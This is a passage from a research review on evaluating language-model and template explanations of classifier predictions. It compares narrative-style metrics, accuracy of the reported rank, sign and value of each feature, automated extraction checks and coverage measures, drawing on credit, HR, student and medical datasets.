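| Diabetes | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 3.71 | 7.46 |
| Stroke | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 4.14 | 7.07 |
| German Credit | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 4.30 | 9.37 |

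About four in ten bigrams in the template texts repeat an earlier one, compared with about one in twenty in XAIstories' texts. The other language-model generators also mostly have distinct-bigram ratios above 0.9, and the pattern is the same on the remaining three datasets. Length can't explain the gap, because XAIstories' text for the 22-year-old is about twice as long as the multi-sentence template's 88 words, which should have lowered its ratio.

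Language models sometimes repeat themselves too. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had open-weight language models explain diabetes and stroke predictions under different prompts. They measured the share of three-word sequences in each text that were repeats, so a higher score here means more repetition.

| How the text was produced | Average words | Repeated three-word sequences |
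|---|---|---|
| Explingo, with example explanations | 38 | 0.001 |
| Plain prompt | 215 | 0.238 |
| Plain prompt, with a second model requesting rewrites | 216 | 0.362 |
| Prompt that names a patient as the reader | 162 | 0.122 |
| Planner, writer and reviewer, for data scientists | 232 | 0.042 |

By the same count, the eight-sentence diabetes template would score 0.30, so one of the language-model set-ups was more repetitive than a template. Length also matters, since Explingo's 38 words leave little room for repetition. But the longest texts in the table repeat very little, so the prompt and how the system divides the work must also have an effect. The figures in Cedro and Martens's comparison therefore apply to GPT-4.1 with prompts that mostly discourage lists.

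### A meaningless text with good scores

Cedro and Martens wrote a six-sentence text that explains nothing, to show how easily the standard measures can mislead. One sentence reads "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". The text mentions no applicant, value or real feature, and would fit any prediction by any model.

| Measure | List | Narrative | Meaningless text |
|---|---|---|---|
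| Distinct-bigram ratio | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Share of verbs | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.19 |
| Share of connectives | 0.071 | 0.096 | 0.13 |
| Perplexity | 4.65 | 15.10 | 17.37 |

The meaningless text scores higher than the narrative on distinct bigrams, verbs and connectives, and nearly as high on the other two measures. Cedro and Martens take this as a reason to replace the standard measures with their own. Their argument against them is sound, but at least one of the replacements fails on the same text. The text's Fluency-Diversity Rate is 0.94²/ln 17.37 = 0.31, the same as the narrative's. The text also contains so many words like "therefore" and "thus" that it would outscore the narrative on the cause-effect measure, whatever its value of r.

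This is to be expected, because none of the seven formulas uses the prediction, the feature values or the attribution scores. They measure the form of a text, which can stay the same when the content changes. A good score on any of them would be of little use to a bank or clinic choosing a generator unless it also checked that the text is about the right person.

### Do the new measures separate the generators?

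Cedro and Martens conclude that their measures distinguish narratives from descriptions more reliably than the standard ones do. Part of the evidence comes from how they treated missing scores. TalkToModel and the original Explingo produce a single sentence, so there is nothing to shuffle and no curve to fit, and six of the seven measures can't be computed for them. The researchers gave both generators the joint lowest rank on those six.

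Comparing TalkToModel with the multi-sentence template shows the effect clearly. Their wording is almost the same, but they differ significantly on the connective and verb measures (p = 0.006 for both) because of punctuation and the ranking rule. TalkToModel also differs significantly from XAIstories on five of the seven measures, but TalkToModel has no score on four of them.

The multi-sentence template allows a fairer comparison because most of the measures can be computed for it. Here are the four curve-based measures that have scores for both the template and XAIstories. A lower score is supposed to mean that the text is more narrative.

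| r divided by the square of | Template, German Credit | XAIstories, German Credit | Datasets where the template did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-bigram ratio | 0.38 | 0.41 | 1 of 6 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1 of 6 |
| Share of connectives | 42.17 | 47.12 | 4 of 6 |
| Share of verbs | 8.93 | 15.52 | 3 of 6 |

On German Credit, the four measures reward repetition, even though they were designed not to. The template scores as the better narrative on all four, although XAIstories uses more verbs (16% of words against 13%) and more connectives (9% against 6%). The template scores better because its r is lower (about 0.14 against 0.38, calculated from the published averages). Its sentences are copies of each other, so its perplexity falls faster, and this outweighs XAIstories' richer wording.

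The curve's close fit doesn't show that r captures anything about how a story progresses. Cedro and Martens report an R² of at least 0.98 throughout, but most texts have five sentences, so the curve has three parameters to fit five points, and a close fit is easy to get. The shuffling measure is also hard to interpret. On Stroke, the template scored 0.24 and XAIstories 0.22, which would mean the template's list depends slightly more on its order than the story does.

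The Fluency-Diversity Rate is the only measure, old or new, on which the multi-sentence template and XAIstories differ significantly at the 5% level (p = 0.012). The two aren't necessarily equivalent on the other measures, because the test compares average ranks over only six datasets, and two generators must differ by about 3.7 places out of seven to count as different. For example, XAIstories has a higher distinct-bigram ratio on every dataset, by at least 0.3, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.105).

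The Fluency-Diversity Rate works because of the distinct-bigram ratio. On German Credit, XAIstories' squared ratio is about 2.5 times the template's, but its Fluency-Diversity Rate is only 1.7 times as high, because dividing by the logarithm of perplexity favours the template's more predictable text. The plain ratio shows the difference more clearly and takes a few lines of code. The study therefore provides good evidence that these language-model texts are less repetitive than templates, but weak evidence that the new measures detect narrative.

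### Sameness across many texts

All of these figures are computed on single texts and then averaged over cases, so they can't show whether one applicant's explanation resembles another's. For example, the original Explingo's sentence for the 22-year-old includes none of her values, so another applicant whose features pushed the prediction in the same directions could get the same sentence word for word. Each text would look varied on its own, with a distinct-bigram ratio of 0.88 by the count used above, but pooling the two would halve the ratio to 0.44.

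*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) introduced the measure by pooling all of a chatbot's replies and counting the distinct bigrams, because chatbots of the time often gave the same safe answers to different messages. On film dialogue, four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of one system's output, though none of the four contains much repetition on its own.

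For a template, the two ways of counting give very different results. Suppose the eight-sentence diabetes template explains 30 patients, each feature either raises or lowers the risk, and the contributions are whole numbers from 1 to 35. The 30 texts contain 2,130 bigrams, but the template can produce only 100 different ones. The ratio of different bigrams to all bigrams is about 0.5 within a text and below 0.05 across the set. A language model's ratio would also fall with pooling, so a fair test would pool the same number of words from each generator.

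Another measure, Self-BLEU, scores each text by how many of its word sequences also occur in the other texts, then averages the scores. A higher score means the texts are more similar. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) applies it to ten outputs per prompt. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) applies it to 300 generated documents at a time and notes that documents can resemble one another even when each is varied within itself. In its tests, the settings that gave lower perplexity also made the documents more alike.

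Neither Cedro and Martens nor Musicco and colleagues report a measure of this kind for explanation texts, although both had enough texts to compute one. The best available evidence comes from other kinds of writing. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, gave 18 language models 112 everyday writing tasks, such as emails and social media posts, and collected up to ten answers to each. Every model's answers had a more varied vocabulary than the human texts in the same category, but the models often began their answers to the same task in the same way. For Mistral Large, about 92% of the answers to a typical task shared their first five words. For the least repetitive model, about 32% did. Mistral Large was average in vocabulary variety, so a measure computed within each text would not have detected this repetition.

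Other studies report similar results. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that stories by ten language models resembled each other more than human stories did, and that neither raising the temperature nor telling the models what to avoid made much difference. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) covers more than 70 models and reports similar answers across models as well as within each one, so switching to another provider may not reduce repetition much. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites evidence that rigid formatting in a prompt reduces variety, and explanation prompts tend to fix the length, order and tone.

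These results may not apply directly to explanations of model predictions. Roongta and colleagues asked for the same text repeatedly, while an explanation generator receives new values and scores each time, which should add some variety. But stories and social media posts give a writer far more freedom than five sentences about a loan, so explanations could also be more repetitive.

The printed examples for the 22-year-old may show stock phrasing. XAIstories says her age "might typically raise concerns", and XAIstories Narratives uses the same words about the size of her loan. Both texts then add that her age did not outweigh "positive signals". Each phrase occurs only once per text, so the distinct-bigram ratio can't detect this repetition across texts. Two texts about one person are too few to show how common such phrasing is, but they suggest what to look for in the other 1,258.

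Searching for typical "AI words" would probably be less useful. In Roongta and colleagues' tests, most models used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did. Stock phrases in credit explanations are more likely to be about credit, and finding them requires comparing the explanations with each other.

### When fixed wording is better

Explanations need not vary in wording the way a chatbot's replies or a novelist's books should. When two applicants get template explanations, any difference between the texts reflects a difference in their data or scores. A loan officer, or an applicant who believes the bank treated someone else better, can compare the two texts and see how the cases differ. If a language model instead described a short credit history as "a possible concern" in one text and "some cause for caution" in the other, they would have to guess whether the scores differed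 or the model had just varied its wording.

Fixed wording also makes a generator easier to audit. A template that reports the top five of ten features, each with a positive or negative direction, can produce only 100 different feature sentences, one for each combination of rank, feature and direction. A compliance officer could read all of them before any applicant sees one. A language model's possible outputs are too many to list, so an auditor has to read a sample and assume that the rest are similar.

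The results of automated checks also depend on wording. Musicco and colleagues used two programs to extract claims about direction and order from explanations. One followed fixed rules, such as searching for feature names near words like "raises" or "lowers", and the other was a language model. The language model generally gave the texts higher marks, especially those written for patients, apparently because the rules missed directions that the text only implied. A bank that varies its wording may therefore need a second language model to check the first, and someone will have to check the second model as well. Rules are enough for a template, because the developer knows where each claim will appear.

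Some repetition is good practice. Roongta and colleagues' measure of repeated openings penalises emails that greet the recipient in the usual way, though they point out that correct emails do this. Zytek and colleagues treat a uniform style as a goal, since Explingo's Grader scores fluency by how closely the text resembles the examples.

The main argument against fixed wording is that people who read many explanations may stop reading them properly. This would be dangerous because a template concentrates its information in very few words. For example, only the word "positive" gives the direction in the multi-sentence template's 19-word sentence about credit amount. An officer who has seen that sentence two hundred times could easily miss a change to "negative". The concern is plausible but lacks direct evidence. The 15 people who rated explanations for Musicco and colleagues saw six texts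 each, which is too few to show whether attention fades. A proper test would give officers a long series of cases with a few planted errors and compare how many they catch with fixed and with varied wording.

Varied wording might not solve the problem. Readers could tire sooner if they have to look for the direction of each feature's effect in a different place in each explanation. To keep officers alert, a bank could use fixed sentences and highlight anything unusual about a case, such as a feature that rarely ranks first.

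Repetition within a text is harder to defend, since using a phrase like "influence on the prediction" five times doesn't help readers compare or check anything. A developer can remove most of it without a language model by grouping features that pushed the prediction the same way. The diabetes patient's explanation would become "Glucose (35 percentage points) and BMI (15) raised the predicted risk." This sentence has 11 words instead of 18, repeats no bigram and keeps both numbers. The next patient's explanation can follow the same pattern.

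## Whether the text reports direction, order and values correctly

A text with varied wording can still report that a loan applicant's age counted against her when it counted in her favour. The attribution scores and the applicant's data show each feature's rank in importance, the direction in which it pushed the prediction, and its value for that applicant. Anyone who has the scores and the data can check a text on all three without knowing anything about credit or medicine.

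### Rank, sign and value accuracy

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues proposed a percentage for each of these facts, and later studies have largely kept them. Rank accuracy is the share of features that the text puts in the right place in the order of importance. Sign accuracy is the share whose direction it gets right, and value accuracy is the share whose value it gets right. All three use the same formula:

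Accuracy = Σ δ(x_j, x_j*) / (n − u)

Here x_j is the rank, sign or value that the text gives for feature j, x_j* is the true one, and δ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The text covers n features but gives no x_j for u of them, and the sum leaves those out.

Suppose a text about the 22-year-old German Credit applicant reads: "Her loan of 3,632 raised her risk the most. Renting lowered it, as did her age of 25 and, least of all, the length of the loan." All four directions are correct, so sign accuracy is 100%. Renting and age are in the wrong order, so only two of the four ranks are correct and rank accuracy is 50%. The text gives three values and gets her age wrong, so value accuracy is 67%.

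Rank accuracy is the strictest of the three, because one swap puts two features in the wrong place. If the measure counted pairs instead, five of the six pairs in this text would be in the right order. The formula also does not account for how far apart the scores are. Swapping credit amount and age, whose scores differ by 0.01 in size, lowers rank accuracy as much as swapping age and housing, which differ by 0.08.

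Studies differ in how they score values that a text leaves out. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts them as correct, which would raise the example's value accuracy to 75%. Musicco and colleagues report a value accuracy of zero for texts that deliberately give patients no figures. Value accuracies from different studies are therefore comparable only if the texts state most of the values.

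### Using a second language model as the reader

Checking thousands of texts by hand is slow, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used a second language model, the extractor, to read them. It receives the text, a description of the dataset and the feature names, but not the scores, which it could use to fill in what a vague text leaves out. For each feature it finds in the text, it returns a rank, a direction (+1 or −1), a value if the text states an exact one, and any reason the text gives. Ordinary code then compares the ranks, directions and values with the true ones.

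The researchers tested the check, with GPT-4o as the extractor, on 60 faulty texts that a language model had written from scores shuffled among the features. The check flagged all 60. It also flagged 8 of 60 texts that team members had written from correct scores. Seven of those contained real mistakes or overly vague wording, which left one false alarm among 53 correct texts.

These results are good, but the test was small. Zero misses in 60 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. Because shuffling misplaces at least two features, the test also doesn't show how often the check would miss a single reversed sign in an otherwise correct text.

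In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) checked a newer extractor, Grok 4.20, by reading 100 texts themselves. It had extracted the information correctly from 94 of them. The six errors were three wrong values, one wrong sign, one wrong choice of top features and one missed probability.

Order is harder to extract from a text than direction. When He and Martens had five language models read the same 100 texts, average rank accuracy ranged from 86% with Llama 3.3 70B to 91% with DeepSeek-V3.2, while sign accuracy stayed between 95% and 96%. Llama's rank accuracy also varied between 85% and 88% from run to run, even with the temperature at zero. A gap of a few points in rank accuracy between two generators may therefore come from the model that reads the texts.

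Many of these disagreements come from vague wording in the texts. In a football example, ball possession "only slightly" improved a team's odds and attempts on goal gave "a minor boost", so a person would also struggle to tell which mattered more. He and Martens took a majority vote among the five models, which helped in most cases. But 18 texts that they considered correct still failed the check. All five models misread four of these, while DeepSeek read 13 of the 18 correctly but was outvoted.

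Fixed rules cannot replace a language model for checking freely worded text. The sign accuracy of Explingo's texts was 7.5% when measured with Musicco and colleagues' rule-based extractor and 99.9% when measured with a language model.

### Templates are correct by construction

A template generator uses code to fill in each rank, direction and value from the table. If the code is correct, rank, direction and value accuracy are all 100% for every applicant, for every fact that has a blank in the template. A developer can confirm this by testing a few cases, whereas a language model may still make an error after producing 99 correct texts.

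The code can be wrong. If a developer gives it scores for the wrong class, it will reverse every direction in every letter. Because the error is so regular, its cause is easy to find and fix once someone notices it.

Correct code can also produce a sentence that people misread. TalkToModel's text for the 22-year-old gives all five directions correctly, according to the signs in the table. But "positive" there means towards bad credit, so an applicant who takes it to mean towards good credit will misread all five.

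The extraction check can't show which reading is correct. He and Martens's prompt requires the extractor to say whether each feature contributed towards or against class 1, but the template never mentions class 1. The extractor would have to guess, as the applicant does. Sign accuracy is meaningful only if the text names the outcome each feature pushed towards.

### Checking the texts about the 22-year-old

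Cedro and Martens measured how narrative their language-model texts were but did not report whether the texts matched the scores, so the verdicts below come from comparing each printed text with the printed scores by hand, treating a plus sign as a push towards bad credit. A hedged remark, such as that her age "might typically raise concerns", counts as a claim that the feature pushed her towards bad credit.

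| Text | Amount (+0.13) | Age (−0.12) | Renting (−0.04) | Loan length (−0.03) | Sex (−0.03) | Directions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explingo | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | 5 of 5 |
| Explingo Zero-Shot | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1 of 5 |
| Explingo Narratives | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Unclear | 2 of 4 |
| XAIstories | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Not stated | 1 of 4 |
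| XAIstories Narratives | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2 of 5 |

Explingo's text has a perfect score but, like the template, never explains what "the predicted value" is. In the other four texts, which are worded much more freely, 6 of the 18 stated directions are right. All five texts mention the features in the correct order, and every exact value they give matches the table. An applicant who checked her age and loan amount would find them correct and might well trust the rest of the text.

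The verdicts depend on what a plus sign means, which Cedro and Martens show only through an accompanying narrative. But each of the four freer texts contains an error under either convention. In the Explingo Zero-Shot text, all five features push towards bad credit, although their scores have different signs. In the XAIstories Narratives text, amount and age both count against the applicant, although their scores have opposite signs. In the other two texts, features with the same sign push in opposite directions.

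All four explanations misreport the effect of renting. Most people would expect renting to count against a borrower, but in this model it counted slightly in the applicant's favour. One applicant can't show how common such errors are, and her case is unusually hard, but larger studies have found the same pattern.

### Reversing the signs on purpose

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues noticed this in 2024 while testing their measures. They took the top four features for 60 cases from three datasets, reversed the order of importance and flipped every sign. They then had a language model explain the altered tables. In one, scoring five goals made a football team less likely to win an award. They compared each explanation with the original scores.

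A model that followed the doctored table would get almost every sign wrong by this comparison. Judging by the models' normal error rates, about 4% of signs would be right by accident, but the actual percentages were much higher.

| Model | Sign accuracy, true table | Original signs restored, doctored table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98–99% | 29–31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 96% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98–99% | 24–27% |
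| Mistral Large | 98–100% | 15–18% |

The models mostly kept the reversed order, with rank accuracy at 6% or below, but they changed signs back. In the student data, they did this most often for the number of classes a student had failed before. It is hard to write a sensible sentence about how past failures help someone pass, and the models often wrote the opposite.

The experiment is old, and it is artificial because real tables rarely contain four absurd signs at once. On true tables, these models did about as well as people. The human-written texts had a sign accuracy of about 97%. On order, people (94–97%) did better than three of the models (82–91%) and about as well as GPT-4o (90–98%). People were slightly worse on values.

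When the prompt told the models to report rank and sign explicitly, both accuracies rose for every model. In the most extreme case, sign accuracy rose from 77% to 96%. But a real table can easily contain one surprising sign, and that is often the most useful thing in it. If a classifier has learned that past failures help students pass, someone should examine the classifier, and a text that replaces the surprising sign with the expected one hides the problem.

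### Plausible falsehoods in rejection letters

Van den Bulck and colleagues used real, unaltered scores. They trained a random forest on each of four datasets, leaving out protected attributes such as sex, age and race. They then drew 100 unfavourably classified people from each test set and assigned each dataset a decision for the text to explain. Only the credit decision follows directly from the data, and the other three are hypothetical.

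| Dataset | The model predicts | Decision to explain | Risk that triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Bad credit risk | Loan denied | 25% |
| Saudi HR | Employee will leave | Promotion denied | 40% |
| Student | Student will fail the year | Remedial classes | 10% |
| Law | Applicant will fail the bar exam | Law school place refused | 50% |

Five language models wrote a letter of up to 250 words to each person. The prompt contained the person's values, the averages or distributions among people who got the favourable decision, the predicted risk and the threshold. It also listed the three features with the largest scores, with a note that a plus sign means a push towards the unfavourable outcome. One version of the prompt included the protected attributes, another left them out, and a third changed the value of one. The accuracies below are for letters written with the true attributes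 in the prompt.

| Model | Sign, German Credit | Sign, all four datasets | Rank, all four | Value, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% |

The same version of GPT-4.1 that wrote the texts about the 22-year-old got about 93% of the German Credit signs right here. Much of the difference may come from a prompt that explains what a plus sign means, although her case was also harder than most.

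Van den Bulck and colleagues call the most common error a plausible falsehood, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the scores. In 86% of sign errors, the letter cited a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the rejection. The two smallest models did this with 51% to 59% of the helpful features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Overall sign accuracy understates this problem in the small models because features that hurt the person are easy to describe correctly.

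German Credit has the lowest sign accuracy, largely because three values sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a "critical" credit history. These account for 43% of the sign errors in that dataset. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled such a value in a letter to an applicant who had asked for a 48-month loan and had a "critical" credit history. It gave the length of the loan as the reason for the rejection, then explained that the credit history had worked in the applicant's favour and that over 40% of approved borrowers shared it. The model could write this because the prompt included the distribution of credit histories among approved applicants.

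The labels may be part of the problem. The widely used version of German Credit has severe coding errors, so "no checking account" may not describe what the bank recorded. In that case, it would be reasonable for the language models to treat the label as doubtful. The letter would still be wrong about the classifier, which used the value in the applicant's favour regardless of its label.

### Two ways of getting the direction wrong

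In some letters, the language model followed general assumptions about a feature instead of the feature's score. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience lowered the predicted risk of leaving for every employee in the sample who had it. GPT-4o mini reported the opposite effect in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment. In its German Credit letters, the same model put checking-account status first regardless of its actual rank, apparently because lenders usually care about it.

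In other letters, none of the top features supported the decision, and the language model made up support for it. For a third of the students, all three top features pushed towards passing. Ministral and Mistral Large described some of these features as risks. Students who had never failed a class read that their record showed they had "faced challenges in the past".

GPT-4o mini also sometimes replaced an employee's value with the most common value among employees who got the favourable decision, then based a reason on the wrong value. For example, it wrote that employees who did have job offers from elsewhere had had few, and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role.

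The study set the threshold for remedial classes at a 10% risk, so a student's strongest features can all lower the risk and still leave it above the threshold. The prompt gave both numbers, so the language model could have explained this honestly in the letter. Van den Bulck and colleagues chose their thresholds to get enough unfavourable cases, so this situation may be rarer in practice. It will still arise wherever an institution acts on a low risk, as medical screening often does.

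### Why the errors fall unequally on social groups

A language model can apply the same rule to everyone and still make more mistakes about some groups. In the Saudi sample, 53% of the women and 26% of the men had one to five years of experience. If GPT-4o mini always got the top feature wrong for employees with that much experience and right for everyone else, it would be right for 47% of women and 74% of men. The actual figures were 37% and 70%. GPT-4o mini was right for 34% of younger employees and 67% of those over 30.

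Swapping the attributes in the prompt confirmed that the label was not the cause. When the researchers presented young employees as older and changed nothing else, accuracy fell only from 34% to 32%. Accuracy was about twice as high for employees who really were older.

Hiding the attributes from the language model therefore doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. GPT-4o mini replaced the value for outside job offers in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included the attributes and in 20 of 38 when it didn't. Value accuracy for women fell from 95.6% to 84.2%. The study doesn't clearly explain why leaving out someone's sex should have this effect.

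Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 statistically significant differences in accuracy, either between groups or between versions of the prompt. Eleven involved GPT-4o mini and none involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. They attribute the differences to plausible falsehoods, but they list the mechanism as unclear for six of the 19. Most comparisons used groups of about 40 to 60 people, so the study could have missed smaller differences in the better models.

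They worry that institutions will have to pay for accuracy, because the two most expensive models were the most accurate. Cost seems a weak reason to choose a small model. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $7.50 per million tokens of output, so writing a 250-word letter costs a fraction of a cent. Privacy is a stronger reason, because a bank or hospital that can't send personal data to an outside provider has to run a model itself. Ministral, the small model in this study best suited to that, got about a quarter of the signs wrong.

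### Checking and rewriting automatically

Code that can detect a wrong sign can also send the text back for correction, as in a system built by He and Martens. A language model called the Narrator writes the text, and an extractor and a few lines of code compare it with the scores. If they find an error, the Narrator receives a message such as "Feature savings contains an error in value" and rewrites the text. This repeats until the check finds no errors or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

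They tested it on 100 texts about five datasets, including German Credit, Diabetes and Stroke. Each text covered the four most important features. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both the checking and the rewriting, the number of texts with at least one error fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Sign accuracy rose from 96% to 100% and rank accuracy from 91% to 99%.

The starting texts left plenty of room for improvement, because an older model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them and He and Martens chose the worst of its four runs. In a separate test, each language model wrote its own first draft and then revised it twice, with more specific instructions about what to change.

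| Model | Rank, first draft | Rank, revised | Sign, first draft | Sign, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.0% | 100% | 96.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 95.3% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5% | 97.0% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 77.0% | 92.5% | 92.8% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.3% | 89.8% | 92.0% | 98.5% |

Every model improved, and the weakest first drafts improved the most. Stronger models now available would probably write more accurate first drafts. More features make the task harder. With eight features instead of four, the starting texts had a rank accuracy of about 75% by Claude's reading, and two revisions raised it to 94%.

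The best amount of detail to give the Narrator about its errors differed between the two models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best when told only that an error existed, since it could look up the right answer in the original prompt. When a further component spelled out each correction, nine faulty texts remained instead of three. Most of that gap arose because the extractor kept misreading texts that were arguably correct. The detailed instructions were to move sentences and change nothing else, so vague words like "slightly" stayed in. DeepSeek-V3.2 needed the details, with 14 faulty texts remaining without them and 5 with them.

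Errors about the direction of a counterintuitive effect can also survive revision. In one student's case, a lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the original text described it as a disadvantage. Similar errors persisted in one of DeepSeek's texts after two revisions.

The design's main weakness is that the same check guides the revisions and supplies the final count. If the extractor misses an error, the system stops and records a success. He and Martens read the flagged texts by hand but not the ones that passed, relying on the earlier result of no misses in 60. A missing value also counts as correct, so the Narrator can resolve an error by deleting the wrong number. A bank could reduce both risks by using a different company's model for the final check, as Van den Bulck and colleagues did, and by having people read a sample of the texts that pass.

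A simpler option is to use the code, which already has the correct rank, sign and value of every feature. A developer could have it write the phrases that state them and leave only the connecting text to the language model. The directions would then be right from the start, provided a final check confirmed that the surrounding sentences didn't contradict them.

### When a reviewer has other goals

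In two versions of the system, He and Martens also added a reviewer that looked only at how well the text flowed. Rank accuracy fell on four of the five datasets in one version and on three in the other, and the average dropped from 91% to 88% and 86%, respectively. After two revisions, 25 and 28 of the 100 texts still had errors, only slightly fewer than the original 30.

The reviewer often suggested grouping all the features that helped a person, which reads better but changes the order. It sometimes suggested reversing a feature's direction to make the story more sensible, though average sign accuracy still rose slightly. Some of the damage may come from the set-up, because these versions kept revising texts that were already correct.

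Some of these rank errors may do little harm, because the extractor usually treats the order in which a text mentions features as their order of importance. Grouping features by direction is a good way to make a template less repetitive, but with this extractor it would lower the template's score. A text that groups features can still make their order of importance clear by giving the size of each contribution or saying which feature mattered most.

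Musicco and colleagues' system, XstrAI, first puts each case into a fixed record called an ExplanationCard, which contains the prediction, the person's values, the scores with their directions, and a list of claims the text must not make, such as medical advice. One language model plans the text for a patient, a clinician or a data scientist, a second writes it, and a third reviews it against the card. The reviewer has several goals at once and can send the text back at most twice. It judges the text directly, whereas He and Martens's check extracts claims for code to compare.

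In one stroke case, the text listed all the top features as reasons for the positive prediction, although hypertension and gender had lowered the risk. This kind of error is common in Van den Bulck and colleagues' rejection letters. Here the reviewer caught it, gave the text 2 out of 5 and told the writer to separate the features that raised the risk from those that lowered it.

The overall results give weaker support for the reviewer. With a language model as the extractor, sign accuracy was 100% in the texts for clinicians and data scientists but only 70% in those for patients. A single prompt that named a patient as the reader scored 99% without any review. The low figure may partly reflect directions that the patient texts left out, just as a value accuracy of zero reflects missing numbers. The published averages don't separate omissions from errors, but both leave the patient without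 a correct statement of whether a feature raised or lowered the risk.

Both open-weight models in this study, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 31B, got at least 99% of the signs right with a plain prompt. That suggests a hospital may not need an outside provider to get the directions right. The task was easier than Van den Bulck and colleagues', though, because high glucose or old age usually raises the risk of disease, which matches what a language model would have learned in training.

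XstrAI's patient texts also deliberately depart from the order of importance. They move features that a patient can change, such as BMI, up by 0.6 places on average and move the others, such as age, down by 0.3. The aim is reasonable, but a patient who reads about BMI first will probably assume that it mattered most. The text could name the most important feature first and then say which ones the patient can change.

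## Which of the driving features the text mentions

The accuracy formulas count only the features a text mentions, so a letter about a refused loan could have a sign accuracy of 100% by describing one easy feature correctly and omitting the rest. An accuracy figure therefore means little without coverage, which measures how much of the prediction a text accounts for.

### Two measures of coverage

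Feature coverage is the share of the k features with the largest absolute scores that the text mentions. Researchers choose k, usually between three and five. Attribution coverage also takes the size of the scores into account:

Attribution coverage = Σ over the features mentioned of |φ(i)| / Σ over all features of |φ(i)|

The formula uses absolute values because scores with opposite signs would otherwise cancel. The five scores listed for the 22-year-old German Credit applicant sum to −0.09, but their absolute values sum to 0.35.

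Cedro and Martens's multi-sentence template names four of these five features and omits her sex. Its feature coverage is 80%, and its attribution coverage is 0.32/0.35, or 91%. If it had omitted the credit amount instead, feature coverage would still be 80%, but attribution coverage would be 0.22/0.35, or 63%.

The true attribution coverage is lower than 91%, because features outside the list also have scores. Cedro and Martens's shorter illustration for the same applicant includes a sixth feature, the loan's purpose, at −0.03. Adding its absolute value raises the total to 0.38 and lowers the coverage to 84%. They count 11 features in the table, so up to five more could have scores, each with an absolute value of at most about 0.03. Those could raise the total to as much as 0.53 and lower the coverage to as little as 60%.

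Both measures count a mention even if it is misleading. They count the applicant's sex as covered in XAIstories' text, although according to that text her sex "did not significantly sway the prediction".

### Leaving out a driver and adding a false one

Coverage falls when a text omits a feature that drove the prediction, but not when it adds one that didn't, so a text that named every column in the table would have perfect coverage. Detecting additions also requires measuring the share of mentioned features that drove the prediction. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes precision, whether the behaviour an explanation implies actually occurs, from generality, how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers.

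The Jaccard index penalises a text both for omitting driving features and for naming features that aren't among them. It divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either, so two lists of three with one feature in common score 1/5, or 0.20. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.17 for a small language model that saw intensive-care patients' data but no attribution scores.

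The clearest additions are features that the classifier never received. Van den Bulck and colleagues left students' health out of the classifier that predicted who would fail the year, and they said so in the prompt for the letters. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 28% of letters to students in poor health, compared with 2% of letters to those in good health. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome, which gives the student a false reason and is worse than leaving a reason out. When the researchers changed only the health label from good to bad, mentions rose from 2% to 44%.

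Features that the classifier used but that ranked below the top three are harder to judge. The prompt gave only three scores, so anything a letter implied about another feature's influence was a guess.

Even the best letters contain such guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6's letter to the applicant who wanted a 48-month loan had perfect rank, sign and value accuracy and mentioned all three top features. It also suggested asking for less money, because 5,096 Deutsche Mark was nearly double the average among approved applicants. Claude had no score for the amount, so it could not determine whether the amount had counted against this applicant.

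### Who decides where the text stops

A template that names the top k features has 100% feature coverage by construction if coverage is measured with the same k. The text never mentions the remaining features, so the reader can't tell whether they carried 5% or 50% of the attribution.

For language models, developers often impose the same limit through the prompt. Zytek and colleagues, like He and Martens, gave the model only the top few features, while the XAIstories prompt sets how many to mention. A perfect result in any of these systems means that the text mentioned every feature on a short list that the language model did not choose.

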